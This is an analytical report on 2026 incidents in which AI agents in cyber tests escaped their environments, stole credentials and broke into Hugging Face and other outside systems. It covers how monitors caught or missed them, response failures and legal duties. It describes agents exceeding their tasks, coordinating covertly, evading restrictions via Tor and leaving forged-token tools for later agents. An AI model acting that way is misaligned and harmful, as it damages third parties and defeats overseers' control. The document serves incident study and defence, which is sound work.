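| Auto mode | 66% of actions blocked | 7% of actions blocked | 55% of actions blocked |
| Review after the run | About 1% of actions flagged | Incident flagged, because of the model's own comments | About 50% of actions flagged during the attack |

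The cyber classifiers are of little use here, although they appear to perform best. When they were also given the instructions, they triggered almost immediately because the prompt described an attack, so they would also have stopped every legitimate cyber test. Anthropic reports that its new blocking monitors reliably catch the behaviour in these incidents, but it built them after the first three were discovered.

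After the incident, OpenAI built a test that measures how often a model attacks infrastructure outside its task during ExploitGym. With the system prompt and harness (the software around the model) of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, the rate could fall to less than 1% of the rate with the lighter prompts OpenAI uses for research models. The Codex prompt tells the model to stay within bounds and avoid harmful actions. This result is encouraging because a prompt can set boundaries without stopping a model from showing what it can do against its assigned target.

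However, the experiments were preliminary, and a relative reduction does not show how many attacks remain. If the change cut the rate of attacks on infrastructure from one run in 100 to one in 10,000, there would still be about three attacks in 30,000 runs.

All these tests also benefit from hindsight. Engineers who know how an incident unfolded can tune a monitor to recognise it, and OpenAI says that hindsight improved its searches for this kind of behaviour. The next incident may look different. Before July, Anthropic had never tested a cyber exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its scope. A replay also keeps the agent's recorded actions fixed, whereas a live agent might react to being blocked. Finally, an alert prevents nothing unless somebody acts on it, as OpenAI's alert of 27 June showed.

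Fresh simulations avoid the fixed record, but models may notice that they are simulations. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models that often reasoned about being tested respected warnings more in real use than in comparable tests. This is surprising, because noticing a test might be expected to make models look safer than they are. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the tests are useful for comparing models but less useful for predicting exact rates.

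Although it is only one case, the September incident is better evidence for OpenAI's monitoring than the replay, because the monitors had to detect an escape that was new to them.

### How rare events add up

Anthropic's first search found six affected runs among 141,006:

6 / 141,006 ≈ 0.0000426, or about 4.3 per 100,000.

If each run independently carried this risk, the chance of at least one affected run among 10,000 would be

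1 − (1 − 0.0000426)^10,000 ≈ 0.35, or about 35%.

By the same formula, an evaluator that ran a test 1,000 times before using it would have about a 96% chance of seeing nothing wrong. It would need about 70,000 trial runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case.

These figures are only illustrative because the six runs were not independent. Four of them attacked the same business in the same scenario. Counting three incidents instead of six runs lowers the 35% to about 19%. Neither percentage describes any particular test, because the risk depends on the scenario. Ten thousand runs might produce many such break-ins in the scenario with the colliding name, but would produce none in a properly closed scenario.

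The 141,006 runs do not include the overlooked set that produced the fourth incident, so changing the count of affected runs from six to seven would give the wrong rate. Anthropic's wider search found the same seven affected runs among about 481 million transcripts, or about 1.5 per 100 million. That rate is nearly 3,000 times lower than six in 141,006, mainly because most of the transcripts showed no sign of internet access.

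The open connection was probably much more common than the break-ins. If it was present whenever a faulty scenario ran, one probe of the right route would have found it on the first day, without waiting for a model to misuse it.

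## Incident response shared between developers, platforms and suppliers

After a model breaks into another company's systems, the developer has records of what the model did, the victim has records of what happened on its servers, and a supplier may be the only one able to fix the flaw. Responding involves eight tasks, which are detecting the activity, stopping it, working out who is behind it, notifying the people affected, preserving evidence, removing the intruder's access, repairing the weaknesses and publishing an account of the incident. OpenAI took nine days after the first theft of Hugging Face's credentials to learn that its own agents were responsible, although its staff had seen warnings well before the theft.

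### Warnings in May, June and July

The first warning came in late May, when an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using a message board and noticed cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security tool reported that something was scanning machines across the research environment. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym test. According to OpenAI's August report, they also found that the agents were using the package server as a message board and to reach other systems. The staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop, although agents had taken control of the server the day before.

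OpenAI has not explained this advice. Scanning is normal in a test of hacking skills, so the responders may have thought the agents were doing their job. That would not account for the message board, since the agents were supposed to be working separately.

On 5 July, after the server's outage, responders found signs of the takeover and opened a security incident. They replaced the server, kept a copy of its storage, and on 6 July reported the flaw to JFrog. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July. As a response to an ordinary intruder, this was quick and fairly competent. The responders identified how the agents had become administrators and closed that route.

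However, they don't seem to have established what else the agents had been doing. The leaders of the July response did not know about the message board, which on-call staff had identified eight days earlier and another team nearly six weeks earlier. OpenAI says the rebuild erased the board as a side effect. The storage that the responders had saved probably contained the messages, so they might have learned from reading it that agents were cooperating and had been on the internet.

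In IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), security expert Jake Williams says OpenAI's security team knew agents were exploiting the package server and still did not add enough monitoring. Williams calls this "nothing short of negligence". The criticism is harsh but mostly fair for the restart of 7 July, when OpenAI put agents back behind a new copy of the server despite knowing that agents had controlled the original for nine days.

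Criticism of any one person is less fair, because the knowledge was spread across teams. A researcher sees an agent that leaves notes for other agents as a curious training result, and a security engineer sees an unknown administrator account as a break-in, but neither would necessarily think to tell the other. OpenAI says that such behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety and security incidents.

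Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's investigation excluded OpenAI's own investigation process and planned remedies, and CrowdStrike was working for OpenAI's outside lawyers. So no independent public account explains why the test continued on 27 June or who approved the restart.

### The alert of 19 July

The alert that finally led to a shutdown concerned unusual identity requests by the package server's accounts. These are the main events in the hours that followed, according to OpenAI's table:

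| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 July, 12:03 | The security tool raises the alert |
| 14:43 | Agents use stolen tokens to read 956 secrets |
| 15:59 | Agents take full control of a host |
| 16:48 | An agent creates a new administrator account on the package server |
| 17:34 | An agent captures the flag in its assigned test |
| 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the ExploitGym runs |
| 20 July, 00:55 | Responders delete the new administrator account |

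The August report says that OpenAI stopped the runs "shortly after" investigating the alert, but its table lists the first stops 5 hours and 34 minutes after the alert. The alert came at about five o'clock on a Sunday morning in California, which may explain some of the delay. Agents keep working while most of the staff who would notice them are at home. The alerts of 27 June and 5 July also came on weekends, as did most of the intrusion at Hugging Face.

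In the first hours of 20 July, responders disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages, removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, and shut down six groups of containers. Later that day, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running and cut most of the environment's outbound connections. By 23 July, it had reported that all workloads using the research model's family had been shut down. On 25 July, it stopped all training and use of the research model and models derived from it.

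This took six days partly because the company had to find everything it wanted to stop. A laboratory may run copies of one model in many experiments, some under names the responders don't recognise. OpenAI is now building a tool that can find and halt tests across the company by type of workload, agent or task. The tool would have been most useful in June, when stopping one test might have been enough.

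### The signing key in the cache

The agents that regained administrator access on 19 July ran on a different model from those that had stolen the package server's signing key on 13 July. The earlier agents had left the encrypted key in the server's cache, with the means to decrypt it and a program for forging tokens. Anyone who could reach the server could read that part of the cache without logging in.

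The key still worked because OpenAI had not noticed the theft and so had not replaced it. The earlier agents' sandboxes were temporary, but the server's cache outlasted them, and the later agents used the same server.

It would be slightly misleading to call this a failed clean-up. OpenAI had rebuilt the server a week before the theft and did not start its next clean-up until after the alert of 19 July. Nobody had overlooked the key while tidying up, because nobody knew there was anything to tidy. The episode still has lessons for anyone cleaning up after agents:

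- Deleting the intruders' accounts achieves little while they can sign new tokens, so responders have to replace the signing key as well.
- Wiping the server would not have been enough either. OpenAI found that agents had also sent a signing key to an outside site.
- Shared storage can hold finished tools as well as stolen data. A later agent may be able to use a tool that it could not have built.

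Responders also have to decide how much of a compromised system to trust. OpenAI rebuilt one server on 5 July, but after 19 July it rebuilt the whole cluster, including its database and storage. Hugging Face rebuilt roughly a third of its infrastructure. In an article for SANS, a security training organisation, Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote the Cloud Security Alliance's post-mortem, explains that the agents had scattered test code across the servers and responders could not tell it from rootkits, which are programs that hide an intruder's presence. Rebuilding is expensive, but responders can do it without understanding everything the intruder did.

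### How OpenAI and Hugging Face found the connection

Hugging Face detected the intrusion with the help of language models that sort through its security alerts. They picked out a combination of signals that revealed the compromise. The agents first obtained credentials early on Saturday 11 July. The company probably responded on Monday 13 July, because it said in a notice on Thursday 16 July that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week", and the last recorded action was on Monday afternoon. It has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a person within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend slowed its response.

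By 16 July Hugging Face had removed the intruders, reported the attack to law enforcement and told the public. It knew that a system of AI agents was responsible but not which model they ran on. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, later wrote that the company had suspected a frontier lab because the agent was so sophisticated, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*, but a suspicion of this kind does not identify which lab to contact.

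OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its data was safe. Neither company realised that OpenAI was the source of the attack.

The connection came from OpenAI's separate investigation of the 19 July alert. Its responders found that agents had been storing files in an account on an outside service, which OpenAI calls Organization 1. They preserved the files and found Hugging Face credentials among them. On 20 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel these credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because an attacker had taken them. Hugging Face had also found the name of OpenAI's package server and the same outside account. A shared credential alone might have had an innocent explanation, since agents often picked up credentials that were already public, but the three matches together left little doubt that the incidents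 were connected.

Luck played a large part in the discovery. According to OpenAI, the activity that set off the alert was not part of the attack on Hugging Face. If the agents had left OpenAI's own infrastructure alone that Sunday, there would have been no alert. Reuters' *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026) reports that OpenAI noticed the hacking only well after Hugging Face had contained it and the FBI knew about it.

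OpenAI could probably have connected Hugging Face's notice to its own tests on 17 July. The notice described agents working from a swarm of short-lived sandboxes, with software that looked like a security-research harness. This fits a developer's cyber test, and OpenAI had restarted its own ten days earlier. The agents had mentioned Hugging Face often in their reasoning and messages, so searching those records for the name would very likely have identified them. Delangue told Fortune (2026) that analysing agents' logs is "101 of agent monitoring", and he did not understand why frontier labs weren't doing it. Finding the agents two or three days sooner would not have helped Hugging Face, which had already removed them. But if OpenAI had stopped its tests on 17 July, the agents could not have taken over OpenAI's own cluster two days later.

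### Forensic work that commercial models refused

Hugging Face first tried to reconstruct the attack by giving its records to frontier models through the providers' commercial services. The analysis required sending large amounts of real attack code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. Hugging Face did not name the providers.

Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese lab Z.ai whose weights anyone can download, and ran it on its own machines. The evidence, which included working credentials, therefore never left the company. Agents using the model reconstructed the timeline, listed the stolen credentials and separated real damage from false trails. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of days. In the passage that Schneier quotes, the company adds that the model helped decipher most of the commands and files that the attackers had encrypted.

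The safeguards could not easily distinguish a responder trying to understand attack code from a criminal trying to improve it, because both might submit the same code and the criminal can claim to be a responder. Hugging Face says its experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. Willison calls the incident the strongest case yet that unequal access to models is harming security.

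OpenAI's remedy is vetted access: a provider verifies a defender's identity, then lets them use its models for security work it might otherwise block. By its first disclosure on 21 July, OpenAI had added Hugging Face to its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, and it encouraged other defenders to apply. Vetting addresses the central problem because the provider can judge the person as well as the text. But approval a week after a break-in is of little use in the emergency, and a small company may not hear of the programme until it needs it.

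Lee prefers preparation that does not depend on a provider. He recommends that companies test a downloadable model on security work before an incident, because "an exception process is not a fallback; a tested model is." But a capable model needs expensive hardware, which Hugging Face had and a small business probably does not. The best downloadable models are also somewhat weaker than the best hosted ones, and attackers can download them too.

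Even a victim with vetted access to hosted models has another reason to keep a local one. OpenAI's agents carried out the attack, and OpenAI also sells access to hosted models. A victim that sends its evidence to a hosted model could be sending it to the company it is trying to identify. That might have helped in this case if somebody at the provider had recognised the material, but a victim would normally want to choose when to share it.

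It is sensible for ordinary companies to apply in advance for vetted access, and to arrange for someone else to run a local model if they cannot run one themselves. Even with these preparations, the evidence will not be easy to read. Lee reports that the records at Hugging Face were full of the agents' monologues and misleading test code, so responders had to work out which parts described real events.

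### Anthropic and AISI

Anthropic found the incidents through a search rather than an alert. It began the search on Thursday 23 July and had identified three incidents by Friday. It notified Irregular and the three affected organisations on Monday 27 July and published its account on 30 July. The two organisations it could reach at that point had not noticed anything, and it was still trying to contact the third.

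Some of these intrusions dated back to April. Anthropic found the fourth incident in August, but it had happened in January, so the victims were presumably unaware of it for about seven months. By the time of its later assessment, Anthropic had notified everyone affected. PyPI was the only outside party to act on its own. Its automatic security systems removed the malicious package, apparently with no indication that it came from a test.

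Anthropic had no difficulty with attribution because it started from its own transcripts, which showed both the model and the target. Hugging Face started from the damage and had to look for the attacker. This works only if the victim notices the damage. Hugging Face, a technology company with a security team and its own AI tools, did notice, but the smaller businesses in Anthropic's cases probably never would have on their own. A developer that waits for complaints will therefore miss many of its incidents.

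Anthropic waited a weekend after identifying the victims before telling them. A brief warning on Friday would have been better, because others could presumably still exploit the weaknesses the models had used. However, the delay was short compared with the months before it, and the tests had already stopped.

AISI responded the fastest once it had an alert. On the morning of 28 July, its security monitoring detected data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found its malicious proposal on GitHub. They declared a security incident and disabled internal access to the most capable models. Within an hour, AISI had ended all the test runs and isolated the machines.

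However, the agents had been misbehaving since 25 July. AISI had no monitoring designed for the test, so its alert came from general network monitoring. The agent was using Tor to get around some of GitHub's restrictions, and the misconduct might have continued for longer if it hadn't.

AISI told GitHub before publishing, and the two worked together to remove what the agents had left and to notify the users the agents had contacted. But OpenAI says it heard from AISI only on 3 August, six days after the containment and a day before AISI's report came out. A developer could be running the same model under similar conditions elsewhere, and a two-line warning would be enough for it to check, even if the evaluator wants to understand the incident before describing it.

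OpenAI also learned of a second problem because of its own disclosure. Its announcement of 21 July prompted Anthropic's search, which led Anthropic to notify Irregular on 27 July. Two days later Irregular told OpenAI that OpenAI's models had broken into a real website from one of its tests. This is a good argument for publishing early, even at the risk of mistakes. Both companies' first accounts contained some. OpenAI misdescribed the agents' route to the internet, and Anthropic drew conclusions about its models' beliefs that it later withdrew. An early report is more useful if it describes what happened and leaves the explanation for later.

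### Who did each task

The OpenAI column covers only the July intrusion at Hugging Face and the related compromise of OpenAI's own systems.

| Task | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI | Who could have acted sooner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Hugging Face on its servers; OpenAI on its own network | Anthropic, by searching old records | AISI's security team | OpenAI staff who saw the message board in May; Anthropic and Irregular, by testing the connection; AISI, by watching the runs |
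| Stop | Hugging Face removed the agents; OpenAI shut down tests and models from 19 to 25 July | Nobody intervened during the runs; Anthropic halted further tests | AISI, within an hour of the alert | OpenAI's on-call staff, on 27 June |
| Attribute | OpenAI and Hugging Face together | Anthropic | AISI | OpenAI, by searching its records on 17 July |
| Notify | OpenAI told Hugging Face, JFrog and other service owners | Anthropic told Irregular and the victims | AISI told GitHub, OpenAI and others | Anthropic, on 24 July; AISI, by warning OpenAI on 28 July |
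| Preserve evidence | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Anthropic | AISI | OpenAI saved the server's storage on 5 July but could have examined it more closely |
| Remove access | OpenAI and Hugging Face, each on its own systems | The victims, with Anthropic's help; PyPI removed the package | AISI and GitHub | OpenAI, if it had noticed the stolen signing key on 13 July |
| Repair | OpenAI, Hugging Face and JFrog | Anthropic and Irregular | AISI | JFrog, if OpenAI had investigated and reported the first flaw in May |
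| Publish | Hugging Face on 16 July; OpenAI on 21 July | Anthropic on 30 July | AISI on 4 August | None of them waited long once they knew the main facts |

Developers and evaluators appear most often in the last column because they had the transcripts. JFrog could not start fixing a flaw that nobody had reported to it, and Hugging Face could not stop a test that another organization was running. Suppliers and platforms can limit the damage on their own systems, but they usually depend on the developer to tell them what caused it.

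### Rules for escalation

In its August report, OpenAI promises to add a procedure for misaligned models to its existing plan for safety incidents. It will set severity triggers, which are kinds of behaviour that staff must report upwards, and a required response for each severity level. Examples include trying to get around a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents or runs, and getting past another company's security controls. The plan will also specify which teams take part and who may pause or end an activity, isolate systems, arrange for affected parties to be told, and approve a restart.

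The most concrete rule requires a pause if staff cannot show within 30 minutes that a serious alarm is false. OpenAI wrote it for alerts from its monitoring of models' reasoning, but applying it to the earlier alerts shows what it would change.

On 27 June the alarm was real, and the responders knew that agents were scanning the network. The rule would have required a pause. Instead, the staff on call apparently asked whether there was enough reason to stop. On 19 July, even with 30 minutes to notify people and another 30 to investigate, the rule would have led to a pause by 13:03, probably early enough to prevent both the theft of the secrets and the takeover of the host.

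A rule like this also protects the person making the decision. An engineer on weekend duty may hesitate to stop another team's expensive experiment, especially if the alarm might be false. Lee's summary of the post-mortem recommends naming a human owner for agents and granting shutdown authority in advance. IANS advises companies to define when unexpected behaviour becomes an incident, with thresholds for activity such as scanning and credential use.

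Restarts also need rules, and OpenAI has said less about these. Its decision to restart on 7 July did more harm than a slow response would have done, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face started running after it. Before a restart, responders should be able to explain how the agents got in, what they did and what they left behind. On 7 July, OpenAI could explain only part of how they got in. It now approves restarts one workload at a time, and in August it had not automatically cleared even lower-risk cyber tests to resume.

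Much of this was still a plan as of August. OpenAI was developing the triggers, and its report does not name the people or positions with decision rights. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a security engineer could overrule a research leader who wanted a test to continue.

Jessica Hebenstreit, another of IANS's experts, criticises OpenAI for not using the report to start and fund a public working group on better practices. This is a little unfair, since OpenAI had said on 4 August that it would meet with national institutes, evaluators and other labs in the coming weeks to improve shared practices for high-risk tests. It also planned to agree clearer rules with its own evaluators for stopping tests and reporting incidents. But a promise to hold meetings is much less than the standing group Hebenstreit wanted.

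### Tasks without an agreed owner

A company under attack by unknown agents has no obvious way to find out whether they came from a developer's test. Hugging Face published what it knew and learned the answer by accident four days later. Network addresses are weak evidence of origin, because the agents worked through a Modal customer's application and other relays. The developer's transcripts are much better evidence. Developers could offer victims a contact point, accept details such as stolen credentials and server names, and promise to search their recent records within a day. They would need a way to verify requests, and a negative answer could still be wrong. Anthropic's first search missed an incident even though the company was looking hard.

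It is also unclear who should tell people that agents used their leaked credentials. In its update of 28 July, OpenAI said its models had used four accounts on four other services during the Hugging Face incident, and a few more in other tests. OpenAI was notifying the services' owners, so the accounts' users would find out only if the services told them. At Hugging Face, agents had shared 14 users' tokens. Hugging Face's notice of 16 July advised everyone to replace their tokens as a precaution, which is sensible advice but easy to ignore. The notice also promised to contact affected parties "directly as required".

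The service knows how to reach the user, and the developer knows what the agent did with the account. The developer could therefore send the service the credential and a list of the agent's actions, and the service could cancel the credential and write to its owner. OpenAI's new plan mentions notifying affected parties "where appropriate" but does not specify when notification is appropriate.

Public statements about an incident can leave out an affected party, as OpenAI's first disclosure did with Modal's customer. A week later, on 28 July, Modal's technology chief confirmed the break-in to reporters, according to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026).

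The companies also have not agreed on what obliges a developer to publish, apart from the legal deadlines that apply to some incidents. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed another incident, in which its agents had targeted a wiki, only after Reuters had written about it. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, but did not say when it had learned of the incident. Whichever account is right, OpenAI decided whether to publish, and it had the most to lose from doing so. Anthropic says it is setting up a regular process for publishing such findings, with criteria for what it reports and when.

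ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Delangue asked OpenAI to release the details for others to study and to provide computing resources worth $100 million for building defences. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes METR's proposal that companies track all such incidents and let independent researchers lead or review the investigation of the worst ones. METR has documented 44 cases of agents at major developers escaping from tests, faking results or acting against their users' intentions.

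The investigators would need enough time and access to do this. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, had six days on OpenAI's premises, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report. Anthropic's agreement with METR runs for eight weeks, can be extended, and allows employees to share confidential information.

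## Legal duties when a test reaches someone else's system

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic largely decided for themselves what to publish about their incidents, though some binding rules may already have applied. The EU and California require developers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents, and older laws on computer crime, business practices and negligence can apply to anyone who causes a break-in. But most of these rules were written for released products or human hackers rather than for models that get out during internal tests.

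The reporting rules stood as follows on 6 December 2026:

| Rule | Status | Deadline for a first report |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | In force | Without undue delay |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Voluntary, for developers that signed it | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| California's SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
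| New York's RAISE Act | Enacted, due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | 72 hours |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Bill in the US Congress | 15 days |

The fixed deadlines all start when the developer learns of the incident, so a developer that never searches its records has nothing to report. Anthropic found its January incident in August, so none of these deadlines would have started before then.

### The EU's AI Act

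Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce risks, including those from developing the models, to document their safety tests, and to report serious incidents, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. The Act counts an incident as serious if it leads to a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. It is unclear whether having credentials stolen and having to rebuild servers would count as serious harm to property.

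The code of practice, published in July 2025, is more specific than the Act and gives developers a way to show that they comply with it. A developer has five days to make a first report after learning that its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI learned on 20 July that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, so it would have had until 25 July to report. It published its first account on 21 July, but a public post is not a report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the code. Meta, whose model also broke into an outside company, declined to sign, but the Act still binds it.

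The code's security terms are mostly about preventing the theft of model weights, whether by outsiders, staff or the model itself. A developer could meet them and still fail to contain an agent. The terms on risk assessment are more relevant to the 2026 incidents because they require signatories to consider both offensive hacking and loss of control over a model.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In October the AI Office judged that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered were insufficient, and it sent both companies formal requests for information (Constantin, *'AI must remain under human direction'*, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the requests covered security, external evaluation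 and monitoring of how models are used (Bot Mutiny, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic*, 2026). The Commission also wants to know how many incidents occurred, whether any affected European companies, and how the two developers have changed their risk assessments since. It received their replies on 24 November.

No formal investigation had opened by 6 December. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open proceedings in December or possibly January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it was assessing the companies' replies. Stanciuc (2026) found no change after that in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

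### The research exemption

Some lawyers doubt that the Commission can act, because the AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development on a model before the developer puts it on the market. Both companies' incidents happened during tests, so on a plain reading the Act seems not to apply to them.

The people who spoke to Bloomberg said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The text of Article 55 gives this some support. It names development as a source of risk that providers must assess, and the word "development" would have little effect if everything before release were exempt.

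The exemption also depends on which model was tested. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* describes only one of the two models in OpenAI's test as unreleased. The other, GPT-5.6 Sol, appears to have been on the market already, so testing it would not count as work before release.

A third reply is that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and the agents did end up on real systems. This reply is weaker because that exception is aimed at people who deliberately test a product outside the laboratory, which neither OpenAI nor Anthropic meant to do. AISI did give its agents access to the open internet on purpose, but it is a British government body, not a provider of models in the EU.

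The exemption therefore looks strongest for OpenAI's research model, which the company never released, and weak for GPT-5.6 Sol. If courts read it broadly, developers would have the fewest duties in the tests where they switch off the most safeguards. That would be strange, but the Act may provide for it. No court has ruled on the question.

### State laws in the United States

SB 53, California's law on the most advanced models, applies to the development stage instead of to later uses, and carries penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. As enacted in 2025, it requires developers to report four kinds of critical safety incident:

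- unauthorised access to a model's weights that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception to get round its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

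Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only the deception category could apply. That category excludes tests designed to provoke deception, but ExploitGym was designed to measure hacking. The spoofed transcripts that METR found at OpenAI look like deception, though OpenAI could argue that this did not make a catastrophe materially more likely. SB 53 covers internal testing in principle, but its thresholds are so high that a developer could break into a large company's production systems and arguably owe the state no incident report.

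The law also requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of how they assess catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. These summaries might mention a weak test environment, but sending them to the state does not warn a victim.

New York's RAISE Act has a much shorter deadline, but it was not in force during any of the 2026 incidents. Its final version closely follows California's law, so it probably has a similar gap.

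### Bills in Congress

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require large developers to be able to shut down their models and to report a "covered incident" within 15 days. These incidents include a model hiding its actions from monitoring or pursuing a goal its developer did not intend, and unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage. Fines could reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for disobeying an emergency order.

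However, an event counts only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. The sponsors cited the break-in at Hugging Face when they introduced the bill on 23 July, but *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models*, from Tom's Hardware, concludes that an identical event would not seem to trigger the new emergency powers. The draft is dated 13 July, as *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* points out, so its drafters could not have had the incident in mind.

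The bill could be read more broadly, because it defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment", and an environment that agents have left is arguably no longer controlled. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", and an ExploitGym run, with its fixed tasks and scores, is certainly structured, so Tom's Hardware is probably right.

The exclusion has a sensible purpose. Developers run many tests in which they try to make a model resist shutdown or hide its abilities, and a government office would learn little from most reports of the model doing so. Congress could still avoid those reports by excluding only events whose effects stay inside the test environment. This narrower exclusion would also better serve the sponsors' stated aim, since Office of Rep. Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill* presents incident reporting as a way to learn from failures.

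The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft in early December, deals more with compensation than with reporting. It would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, so a victim would not have to prove that anyone at the company intended the attack. Proving that intent is the main difficulty under existing criminal law.

### The argument that a crime took place

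In August 2026 Schneier asked why the US government was not charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking. He compared the incident to the Morris worm, which he said was also "an experiment that escaped the lab." The worm was a program that copied itself across the early internet in 1988, and its author was convicted.

Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, examine the question for the law firm Ballard Spahr. The argument for a prosecution needs these premises:

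1. Hugging Face's servers are "protected computers", a category that takes in practically any computer connected to the internet.
2. OpenAI's agents entered them without authorisation and obtained information.
3. What the agents did counts as something OpenAI did.
4. The access was intentional.

The first two are hard to dispute. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) says the same conduct by a human would probably fall under the Act. The third is plausible because OpenAI chose the task, switched off the classifiers and supplied the computers, and a person who uses a program to break in cannot normally blame the program.

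The comparison with Morris fails at the fourth premise. He wrote his program to enter other people's computers and released it onto the internet himself. He intended the access but not the damage, and the appeal court upheld his conviction. OpenAI intended its agents to attack test targets inside an environment it believed to be closed. At the Black Hat conference, its staff said repeatedly that the AI had acted in a way the company "did not intend", according to Fortune's *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (2026). The known facts support that claim, though a defendant would make it regardless.

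Cohen and colleagues offer a second precedent, in which a court allowed a claim against Porsche over a remote software update that unintentionally damaged a car. It has the same limitation, because Porsche sent the update to the car on purpose.

They also cite a CFAA provision with a recklessness standard, and suggest that testing a capable hacking model with its safeguards off and some connection to the internet could meet it. But the wording they quote covers someone who "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization" and as a result recklessly causes damage. The recklessness standard applies only to the damage, and the access must be intentional, so a prosecutor who relied on this provision would still have to prove the fourth premise.

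### Who intended the access

The agents, not a person, chose Hugging Face as a target, and some of their written reasoning acknowledged that the attack was outside their task. If an employee had reasoned that way and then broken in, US law could often hold the company responsible for the employee's intent. Doing the same with a model's reasoning would be a large step, because a model is not an employee or a legal person, and it's unclear whether its written reasoning shows intent in the legal sense. According to Cohen and colleagues, no court has yet decided how to measure intent when an AI system causes an intrusion.

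A prosecutor could instead try to show that OpenAI's staff had the intent. Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) distinguishes three situations. If a user tells an agent to hack someone, the user plainly intends it. If a user gives a capable agent a vague goal, the case depends on whether a break-in was foreseeable. If the agent does something that nobody anticipated, criminal intent is very hard to prove. The firm adds that its analysis of this last situation assumes no earlier incidents of the same kind, and that ignored warnings or disabled safety controls could change the result.

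OpenAI had earlier warnings, in late May and on 27 June, and a prosecutor might argue that its staff showed wilful blindness. Alston & Bird describes this as a doctrine under which courts can treat people as knowing a fact if they deliberately avoided confirming it. The public record fits carelessness better, since the on-call staff investigated the June alert and apparently misjudged what they found. The case for wilful blindness would be much stronger if internal messages showed that someone expected attacks on outside companies and chose not to look.

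seldo, in *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?*, finds a warning in the ExploitGym paper itself, which records that GPT-5.5 captured 90 flags through flaws other than the assigned ones. This is weaker evidence than it seems. An agent that finds a different flaw in the program it was told to attack is still attacking its assigned target, and that is a long way from breaking into a stranger's servers.

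On the public evidence, the intent premise probably fails for OpenAI's July incident. It is even weaker for Anthropic's, because neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew that the tests had an internet connection. A June 2026 executive order directs the US attorney general to prioritize hacking cases that involve AI agents, but it does not change what prosecutors have to prove.

British law has the same difficulty. The basic offence in the Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires intent to gain unauthorised access, and Mishcon de Reya sees a possible gap where someone negligently or recklessly releases a system that can cause harm. The firm also expects the next developer to find it harder to plead ignorance. That is true, but foreseeing a risk is different from intending the result, so the developer's awareness of the risk will matter more in civil cases.

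### Civil lawsuits

The CFAA also lets victims sue, but only over a violation of the Act, so a civil claim has the same problem with intent. California's computer-crime law may be easier to use. It covers anyone who "knowingly and without permission" accesses a computer or causes someone else's computer to be accessed, and it is easier to argue that a developer running agents caused the access than that it carried out the access itself.

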